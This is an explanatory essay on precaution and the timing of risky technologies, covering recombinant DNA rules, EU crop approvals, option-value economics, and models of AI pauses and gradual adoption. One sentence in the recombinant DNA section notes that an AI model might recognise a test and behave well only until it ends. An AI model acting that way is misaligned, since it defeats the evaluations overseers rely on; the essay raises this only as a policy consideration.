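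Staying flexible costs money in AI too. A hospital can switch off a faulty diagnostic model the same day if it still employs enough radiologists who can read scans unaided. Letting them go would save their salaries, but rebuilding the team would take years. Competition pushes towards the cheaper, less flexible choice. Genus and Stirling also point out that urgent problems such as climate change may call for faster and broader change than Collingridge's approach easily allows. They add that he gave little guidance on who should count as affected by a technology or how those people should get a say.

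The dilemma is also less severe for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new engine may be hard to understand, but chemists know what its exhaust gases do, so regulators can act early. The worst delays came when the harm happened in a way scientists had not known about, as with the chemicals that destroy ozone. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose names each cover so many different activities that a single rule for all those activities is likely to miss its target.

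### Can safety come from forbidding risk?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the budget scholar Aaron Wildavsky argued that caution could easily defeat itself. He attacked what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has proved it safe. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new thing, he argued, so part of the proof can come only from trying it. Forbidding the trial until the proof exists therefore keeps people from learning what they need to prove it safe. Meanwhile, existing dangers continue, including those the new thing might have reduced. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to trying to prevent every danger in advance, except where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

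Pesticides illustrate his point about existing dangers. A ban on new insecticides in 1940 would have kept DDT off the market, but farmers would have gone on spraying fruit with lead and arsenic. The chemicals that replaced DDT break down much faster, and chemists had to develop and try those too.

The argument for trial and error is weaker when one error could be too large to recover from, because a society that does not survive a trial learns nothing from it. Some of Wildavsky's admirers come close to recommending unlimited trials, though he did not. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy researcher, defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) argues that supporters of permissionless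 innovation misread Wildavsky, who wanted people to make reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harm and to keep errors small and few enough to learn from.

On that reading, Wildavsky's view was close to that of Morone and Woodhouse, who thank him in their preface for his encouragement. They still differ on what to do when there is little evidence either way, because Wildavsky worried more about the knowledge lost by not trying, while they worried more about the first large mistake. Testing under strict containment can reduce this conflict, because it produces knowledge without exposing the public. Biologists tried this on a large scale in the 1970s.

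### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that a laboratory worker might become infected and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

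In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. The committee asked researchers to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, called for an international conference, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee on the risks. Researchers observed the moratorium voluntarily. At the conference, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they agreed to continue it for the riskiest work and to do everything else under safety guidelines.

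The NIH issued its own detailed version in June 1976. It prohibited six kinds of experiment, including releasing altered organisms outdoors and giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease, although it could grant exceptions. It sorted all other experiments by hazard and required physical containment to match, from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed laboratories with air locks and showers. More dangerous work also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The two kinds of containment fail for different reasons, so a worker who carelessly leaves a door open doesn't also compromise the biological containment.

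Researchers then tried to find out whether an altered organism could escape and establish itself, whether it could pass its new DNA to other organisms, and whether that DNA could make it dangerous. They concentrated on K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that most experiments used. The NIH loosened its rules in four revisions. The table lists each revision with the main evidence available by then, most of it taken from Morone and Woodhouse.

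| Revision | What the NIH changed | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Cut biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level | Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 cells, which all died within days; two years of checks on 64 laboratory workers found none; a 1978 meeting, made up mostly of virologists, judged viral DNA inside K-12 no riskier than the virus itself |
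| 1980 | Allowed more experiments at lower containment | Researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving it to mice; one of 13 combinations caused illness, much less often than the virus alone |
| 1981 | Exempted most K-12 experiments | Several more years of experiments without a known illness |
| 1982 | Removed the last prohibited category, but decided against abolishing the guidelines | The same record, now longer |

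None of these results was conclusive. If nobody in a group of 64 workers carries the bacterium, the true rate among such workers could still be as high as about 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The infectious disease experts who reviewed the early studies at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 warned that antibiotics, starvation or an unusual diet might help the bacterium settle in the gut. Critics of the mouse experiment pointed out that its one case of illness came by a route that had not existed before gene splicing. In a related study, hamsters developed tumours when researchers inserted two copies of a virus at once.

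The case for loosening was stronger than any one study because a disaster required several unlikely events in a row. If escape, spread and danger each had one chance in a thousand, and the three were independent, the combined chance would be one in a billion. But a single circumstance could make two of them more likely at the same time. For instance, antibiotics might make a worker easier to infect and also give drug-resistant bacteria an advantage. Multiplying the three probabilities would then greatly understate the risk.

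The NIH's first large concessions applied to K-12, the strain of gut bacterium that researchers had tested. Limiting them to that strain was sensible, since feeding studies on a gut bacterium reveal little about an organism meant to live on crops. When researchers wanted to protect plants from frost by spraying them with altered bacteria, a federal judge delayed the trial in May 1984, and the argument about outdoor releases started almost from scratch.

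### Good method or good luck?

Thousands of experiments followed without a known injury, but that is only modest evidence for the method. If the feared organisms were never possible, a policy with no rules would have had the same record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that this may have been responsible management, but also raises the possibility that the assessments were closer to a ceremony and that researchers took an existential gamble and were lucky. In the method's favor, some of the tests could have gone badly. If most of the mice had fallen ill, the NIH would have found it very hard to keep relaxing its rules. A gate that relies on such tests is better than one that relies only on the absence of accidents.

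The people in charge also had unusual power over the technology. Public money paid for much of the work, which took place in a limited number of laboratories, and the researchers knew one another. Officials could attach conditions to grants. In 2014, officials used similar powers to pause funding for experiments that might make dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily. By contrast, companies that develop advanced AI mostly pay for their own work, and many of their customers and rivals are abroad.

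Self-interest may have speeded the loosening. In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, and critics said that scientists united once they faced outside control. The NIH was also funding the research it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest, yet experts on nuclear power kept disagreeing in public. They think biologists came to agree mainly because they could test their claims, while nobody could run a realistic test of a full reactor disaster. The comparison suggests that self-interest wasn't enough to produce agreement, but the NIH may still have moved faster than a disinterested body would have. An AI company that decides when to open its own gates has a more direct financial interest in opening them.

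Biologists also benefited because E. coli K-12 stayed much the same from year to year, so evidence about it accumulated. AI developers replace their models every few months, and results for one model may not hold for the next. Unlike a bacterium, a model might also recognise a test and behave well only until it is over.

### Europe's "step by step" rule

In 2001 the European Union wrote a similar approach into law for organisms that leave the laboratory. Directive 2001/18/EC says that people should introduce genetically modified organisms into the environment "step by step", gradually reducing containment and increasing the scale of release. They should take each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones shows that it is safe for human health and the environment. A company must test a modified crop in the field, in ecosystems the crop could affect, before selling it. Consent to sell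 the crop lasts at most ten years, and the company must monitor its effects. The directive also states that living organisms can reproduce and cross frontiers, so even a small release may have irreversible effects.

On paper this is close to the strict form of leaving a safe baseline in small steps, but very few crops have passed the last step and been approved for growing. Approvals stopped in 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new ones until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the Union had caused undue delay through a general moratorium between 1999 and 2003. The panel did not rule on whether the products were safe.

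The Union resumed approving modified crops for import in 2004 and has since allowed dozens into food and animal feed. But European farmers still grew only one modified crop commercially on any scale, a maize called MON810, mostly in Spain. The Union had approved it in 1998 under an earlier directive. In 2010 the European Commission approved a potato with altered starch for industrial use, but the manufacturer withdrew it from the European market two years later, and in 2013 a court annulled the approval because the Commission had broken procedural rules. Another maize, known as 1507, had been awaiting approval for cultivation since 2001. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not authorise it.

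As Wildavsky would have expected, evidence that might have led to approval became scarcer, because developers had little reason to pay for European field trials of crops they did not expect to sell there. Farmers in North America had been growing modified crops widely since the 1990s, but their experience did not settle the matter in Europe.

A defender of the European system can fairly answer that many citizens didn't want these crops, and that a democracy may refuse a technology for reasons other than safety. But the directive's approval test covered only health and the environment, so governments with other objections had to present them as doubts about safety or block the vote. In 2015 the Union changed the law so that member states could refuse cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon opted out of growing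 some or all modified crops.

The NIH could revise its own guidelines, and did so four times in five years. In Europe, a proposal needed the support of governments that had never said what evidence would satisfy them, and their disagreements usually kept the gate shut. Designers of a gate can reduce this danger by stating in advance what evidence would open it, who will judge that evidence, and what happens if the judges can't agree. Proposals to halt AI development need the same details if the halt is meant to be temporary.

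## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible decision?

Delaying an irreversible decision means that people go without its benefits in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when the delay is worthwhile. They studied projects that can't be undone, such as building on wild land, when better information may arrive later. The usual comparison of expected benefits with expected costs favours such projects too much, because it leaves out quasi-option value, the gain from waiting to learn more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher wrote about the environment, but *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) points out that they accepted the idea was general.

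Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present the basic model. A planner decides how much of a tract of land to develop now and how much later, and development can't be reversed. The planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but not in the second, and may learn the second-period benefits before that period begins.

The same reasoning applies to a company about to publish an AI model's weights, which it can't take back once people have copied them. Suppose, ignoring interest, that release earns the company 10 now. Later it earns another 10 if the model proves harmless or loses 24 if the model proves harmful, and the two are equally likely.

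| Choice | If the model is harmless | If the model is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 24 = −14 | 3 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Releasing now is worth 10 + 5 − 12 = 3, so a company that compared it only with never releasing would go ahead. If the company waits until it knows whether the model is harmful, it loses the first 10 but can release a harmless model and hold back a harmful one. Waiting is worth 5, which is more than 3, so the company should wait.

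Quasi-option value is the value of holding back with learning minus the value of holding back without learning. A company that held back and learned nothing would face a second-period gamble worth 5 − 12 = −7 on average. It would turn the gamble down and end up with 0. Holding back with learning is worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 5 − 0 = 5.

Even a company indifferent to risk, which cares only about the average outcome, should wait, because waiting lets it avoid a release that would go wrong.

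The company can reach the same answer by comparing what it gives up by waiting with what it saves. Waiting gives up the 10 that release would earn now, but saves 24 half the time, or 12 on average. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes this kind of saving as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could. Release now therefore makes sense only if it earns more than 12 in the first period. A company that ignored the chance to learn would require only 7, so the difference of 5 works like a tax on early commitment. Henry called the general result, that people should commit themselves less today when they expect to learn more, the irreversibility effect.

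Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a partly invented case, a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco where a wild relative of corn had been discovered. The plant grows back every year and resists several viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper. Fisher and Hanemann assumed only a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring that benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from development and less than $0.8 billion from preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. The large future benefits of development are no reason to hurry, because a planner who waits can still develop the land later.

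### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Business economists use a similar measure, and the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis warns that the two names are easy to confuse. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) treated the chance to invest like a financial option, which its owner may use now, later or never. Their option value is the value of the best plan when waiting and learning are possible, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the release example, that is 5 − 3 = 2.

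*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures are related. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who is already waiting. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what that person gains by waiting, after subtracting what they could have had without waiting.

The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If release earned 15 in the first period instead of 10, learning would still be worth 5 to a company that waited. But releasing now would be worth 8, so the company should go ahead, and the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero. That value is also zero for a project so bad that nobody should ever carry it out, so a zero doesn't by itself mean the company should go ahead.

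Impatience can also make it better to go ahead now. In an example from *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a project costs 1 and then pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. Going ahead now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn whether the project will succeed avoids paying for a failure, which raises the average to 1.5, but that value comes later. Waiting is better only if the decision-maker values a later unit at more than two-thirds of a unit today.

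### What if the answer never comes?

In the release example, the company is certain to learn the truth. If research had only a 50 percent chance of settling the question in time, waiting would be worth 2.5, and releasing now would be better.

Most tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the model is harmless or harmful. Waiting for its result is worth only 1.6, because the company will sometimes release a harmful model that passed and hold back a harmless one that failed. The test has to be right about 88 percent of the time before waiting beats immediate release. Below about 71 percent, waiting is worth nothing, because release would still carry an expected loss even after a pass. Graham-Tomasi argues more generally that the prospect of learning shouldn't affect a decision if nothing people could learn would show it to be wrong.

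Poor tests are a reason to release early only while the possible loss is modest. Once the loss in the example exceeds 30, releasing now is worse than never releasing. If the loss were 1,000, the company would need a test that is right more than 99 percent of the time before it could act on a pass, so waiting would mean not releasing until someone invents such a test.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that people learn just as much whether or not they develop the land. That is reasonable for a wild plant, which botanists can study where it grows. But some harms from AI may appear only when many people use it, in which case people might learn more from a partial release than from waiting. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when development is a matter of degree.

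### When the precaution is the irreversible step

Greenhouse gas emissions and the spending to cut them are both hard to undo. A country that replaces its power stations can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. This weakens the conclusion a number of economists drew from the irreversibility effect, that governments should cut emissions more sharply if they expect to learn more about climate damage.

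Whether to wait depends on both the money a precaution could waste and the damage a delay could allow. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can set up an inspection system for 6 units, which it can't recover. There is an even chance that the danger the system guards against is real, in which case the loss without inspections would be 20. Setting up the system now costs 6, which is better than an average loss of 10. But if the government first finds out whether the danger is real, it pays the 6 only half the time, an average of 3, which is a reason to wait. If a real danger would also do 8 units of damage during the wait, that adds an average of 4 and brings the cost of waiting to 7, so the government should act now.

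In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails the known tests for whether the irreversibility effect applies. When they added learning to a model based on real data, they found that for most parameter values the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today. In Charles Kolstad's 1996 work, the effect also depended on technical assumptions, including how quickly people learn.

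Later estimates tend to favour early action. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour acting early. With realistic figures, it finds that the danger of irreversible damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting.

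Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that whether expected scientific progress should lead people to take precautions sooner also depends on their attitudes to risk. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that more learning always favours precaution only for what seems to be a restricted class of preferences. The irreversibility of release is therefore not enough on its own to justify an AI rule. Its advocates also need to say what the rule would make irreversible, and how soon anyone will know more.

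### The cost of delay in lives

The clearest irreversible harm from delay is that people die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, argues against waiting long for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He writes that "the baseline is not safe", since about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

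In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the year costs in ordinary deaths, counting only the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

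| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when research makes slow but steady progress, but they can still leave a large risk at launch. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch by this calculation is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 percent.

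Some of the answers are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk and no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, but if people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom's more detailed models support pausing after an AI system is built but before its wide release. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years. In one model, the developer doesn't know at first whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. It tests the system repeatedly, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Waiting has quasi-option value here because the tests can produce evidence that changes the developer's decision. Bostrom adds that the tests help only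 if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that these calculations leave out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks for a chance to live a thousand years, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had said openly that he was counting only existing people. In an online discussion of his paper, he said he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. His earlier work found that for someone who counts future generations, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely.

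The treatment of people alive today can also be questioned. Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe can also be read as the share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that killed 96 people in every 100 and gave the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would agree to it, so the average must leave out something that people care about a great deal.

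Delay still leads to deaths, whatever the exact figures. The number depends partly on medical progress. If a breakthrough made without superintelligence cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom says, people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than 10 years of waiting carries now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### Waiting next to a dangerous system

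A pause is also less safe if the systems already in use are dangerous. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the 18 months in which a developer might go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. A pause stops the danger that comes from training each stronger system, but the danger from having the current system in the world continues every month.

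Gan values a short pause at mA − w per month, where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still for a month. In the main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an A of about 1.39. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause at the start reduces the total danger ahead by about 0.117, or roughly a twelfth. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds risk.

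A pause becomes less valuable as development proceeds, and from about month 16 it does more harm than good. By then the current system is very dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A full year's pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Those figures are based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

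An early pause works best in Gan's main scenario, but Bostrom favours a late one, mainly because he expects research on the finished system to be much more productive. When Gan tested a version of that idea, the best date to start the pause moved substantially, to about month 9, only if stronger systems tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge became useless.

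### Who gets to wait?

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly once it ends, leaving people less time to respond. A pause could also become a permanent ban that nobody intended.

Competition can take away the choice to wait. In the standard theory, a firm that faces enough uncertainty puts off an irreversible investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this may fail in a race to build AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Suppose that going first earns a developer 10, going second earns it 4, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100, whoever caused it. If the catastrophe is equally likely whichever developer goes first, each gains 6 by going first rather than second,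 however high the risk is. Neither developer therefore has a reason to wait alone, even though the possible catastrophe is a strong reason for everyone to wait.

A developer with a clear lead could use that time for extra testing. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, partly because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months. A longer wait would require an agreement between rivals, or a government that already had the legal power to make them wait.

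## Should AI be adopted slowly in order to learn about its harms?

In the previous section's release example, the company could find out by waiting whether its model was harmful. But some harms, such as a chatbot's effect on how pupils study, appear only when people use the system. To learn about these harms, the company has to release something, and it must decide how much to release.

As before, full release earns 10 now, and later either earns another 10 if the model is harmless or loses 24 if it is harmful, with both equally likely. Suppose that releasing it to a share s of customers earns 10s now and shows whether it is harmful before the second period. If the company can't withdraw the model from those customers, a harmless model earns 10s + 10 in total and a harmful one 10s − 24s. The average is 5 − 2s, so the best release is the smallest one that still shows whether the model is harmful.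 Releasing to 20 percent of customers earns 4.6 on average, compared with 3 for full release and 0 for never releasing.

If the company can withdraw the model, a harmful one does no damage later. The average is then 5 + 10s, and full release is best. But this assumes the model does no damage before the company withdraws it. If a fully released harmful model would do 30 units of damage in that time, the average would be 5 − 5s, and the smallest informative release would be best again. Being able to reverse a release therefore justifies a large step only if the company can do so quickly.

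A small release may also be less informative than a large one. If a release to a share s of customers reveals the truth with probability s, the best irreversible release is to 80 percent of customers, worth 3.2. If the possible loss is 30 instead of 24, the best share falls to 50 percent, and if the loss is 40 or more, the company should release nothing. The right size of step therefore depends on how people learn about the harm, and economists who model AI adoption make different assumptions about this.

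### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might have seriously harmful uses. In its model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If the harmful uses turn out to be real (a "disaster"), some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

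Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the product of three numbers:

- the chance of a disaster this year
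- the chance that the sector couldn't switch back
- the loss from being stuck with the new technology

At the start, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent × 5 percent, or 1 percent a year, and half of the sectors that switch could not switch back. In the least harmful sector, the damage would equal the output. If that sector were stuck, it would lose 50 times its present yearly output, after discounting, so it should switch only if the new technology is at least 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 25 percent more productive. In the most harmful sector, the damage would be five times the output. No productivity advantage would be large enough to justify switching at first, because the damage grows with productivity.

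In the main calculation, the new technology starts out no better than the old one but improves faster. The old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Applying their rule to individual sectors gives these dates:

| Best time to switch | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
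|---|---|---|
| First sector | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Last sector | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster improvement brings the first switches forward but delays most of the others. The delays arise because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so waiting a few years loses a smaller share of them. The effect is very strong here because the faster growth rate is so close to the discount rate of 4 percent. Raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent multiplies the discounted future damage by seven.

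The finding depends on damage growing in proportion to capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) finds that if the damage stays the same size, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The main article finds the same for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many feared dangers of AI do grow with capability. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, but a better medical or hiring system might make fewer harmful mistakes.

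The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and their inputs are uncertain. For example, the 20 percent chance of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman wanted to include lesser harms. Much of the delay also comes from the assumption that the new technology has no advantage at first. If the technology were 50 percent more productive from the start and improved by 2.6 percent a year, the first sectors would switch at once under the rule, and the last in about year 29.

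The case for regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage will switch too early. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so it treats a damage of 4 as 2. The last sectors would then, by their rule, switch in about year 31 or year 40, instead of year 43 or year 59. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, because disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

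### The case for learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. His 2025 paper, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. When learning depends on use, delaying adoption would delay both the benefits and the evidence about harms.

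Gans's 2024 draft sets out the argument with a two-period model. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage of 4 per period. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. In the first period, society adopts AI at a fraction x of full adoption. If AI is harmful, society discovers this with probability x. If it discovers no harm, it adopts AI fully in the second period.

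First-period adoption is worth x × (1 − 0.2 × 4) = 0.2x on average. The second period can go in three ways:

- With probability 0.8, AI is harmless and full adoption brings 1.
- With probability 0.2(1 − x), AI is harmful but nobody has noticed, and full adoption loses 3.
- With probability 0.2x, AI is harmful and society knows. It loses nothing if it can stop, and 3x if it can't.

Weighting the second period by 0.9 and adding it to the first gives a total of 0.18 + 0.74x if adoption is reversible. This total rises until x = 1, so society should adopt AI fully at once. If adoption is irreversible, the total is 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x², which is highest when x is about 69 percent. A formula printed in the draft would give 94 percent, but it doesn't follow from the draft's objective function.

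The table compares these answers with lab learning and with no learning at all, using the same benefit, damage and probabilities.

| How society learns | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | 100% | 69% |
| In a laboratory that finds a real harm half the time | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, whether society should adopt most of the technology or none of it depends on where society learns about its harms. With these figures, waiting is best if the laboratory has more than a 37 percent chance of finding a real harm. Below that, society should adopt AI fully at once, because it would learn too little by waiting. Improving laboratory tests can therefore make waiting the better choice.

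With these figures, learning by doing doesn't speed up irreversible adoption, which would already be 100 percent without learning. It does under somewhat more pessimistic assumptions. If the probability of harm were 28 percent, the expected damage would exceed the benefit, and a society that couldn't learn should not adopt AI at all. A society that learns through use should adopt it fully if it can reverse the decision, and to about 42 percent if it can't. If adoption is reversible, the experiment is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 39 percent.

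Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when they can reproduce the conditions of real use, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when the result depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once everyone uses it. He writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and associates catastrophic harm with more general AI than exists today. Laboratories can test for some of the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, without releasing the model to the public, so the argument for speeding up release is weakest for those abilities.

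The assumption that learning is proportional to use also matters a great deal. In the magazine article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In his model, however, a trial covering 5 percent of full adoption would miss a real harm 95 percent of the time. Small experiments make sense if society learns much more from the first few users than from later ones. If 1 percent adoption revealed a real harm 63 percent of the time, and larger trials added progressively less, the best irreversible first step in the example would fall from 69 percent to about 15 percent.

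### Sandboxes and speed limits

Companies have their own reasons to try AI on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress can make full installation less attractive, because the firm may be stuck with a system that benefits from only part of the later improvement.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system costs a firm 12 to install in either of two years. If installed now, it earns 10 in the first year and 10 in the second, plus 30 percent of any extra that a newer system would earn. The firm could instead run a pilot this year, which costs 1, earns nothing and lets the firm earn 20 percent more from a system installed next year. If a system installed next year would normally earn 18, the net gain over the two years is 10.4 from installing now, 8.6 from running a pilot first and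 6 from waiting without one. If it would normally earn 30, the gains are 14, 23 and 18.

Tewari's model does not include harm to anyone outside the firm. If such harm is possible, a regulator may want to decide who can use the technology and for how long. Regulators often do this with a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try something new within set limits. British financial regulators introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

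In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors where the possible damage is below some threshold may choose their technology freely, while the others must wait until a fixed date. They prove that if firms bear less than the full damage, some combination of threshold and date is better than no regulation. A higher threshold lets more harmful sectors switch too early, and a later date deprives some sectors of benefits after it has become reasonable to switch. A uniform tax on using AI could also delay adoption, but it couldn't stop firms from switching in the wrong order.

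*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a sandbox designed to produce information. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the number of users in the first release. After seeing the results, it either approves wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a similar trial that the developer chose to run.

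The best size for the trial depends on the ratio of the information's value to the harm the trial may do. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, doubling that ratio makes the best trial four times as large, up to the size that is certain to be informative. A developer will usually want more users than the regulator does, because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and tends to be more optimistic.

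Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct limits to taxes or liability because developers and regulators may disagree about the danger. Suppose a release would earn a developer 2 units but might cause 50 units of damage, for which the developer would be liable. A regulator who thinks the chance of damage is 10 percent expects a loss of 5 and would forbid the release. A developer who thinks it is 1 percent expects to pay 0.5 and goes ahead. Under the same tax, an optimistic developer would also run a larger trial than a worried one, while a limit on users doesn't depend on what the developer believes. Liability is even weaker if the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

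This argument judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so it gives no protection against a regulator who is wrong. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that in many situations, liability and other measures that apply after the harm outperform restrictions imposed in advance. Liability is the better tool if developers know more than regulators, take the danger seriously and can pay for the damage. These conditions are much easier to meet for billing errors made by an AI agent than for a pandemic.

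Guerreiro and colleagues' main result also requires that the regulator can reverse the first release. If the release can't be reversed, they say the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This rule leaves out the cautious option from the beginning of this section, in which a company permanently releases the model to 20 percent of customers and extends it to everyone else only if it proves harmless.

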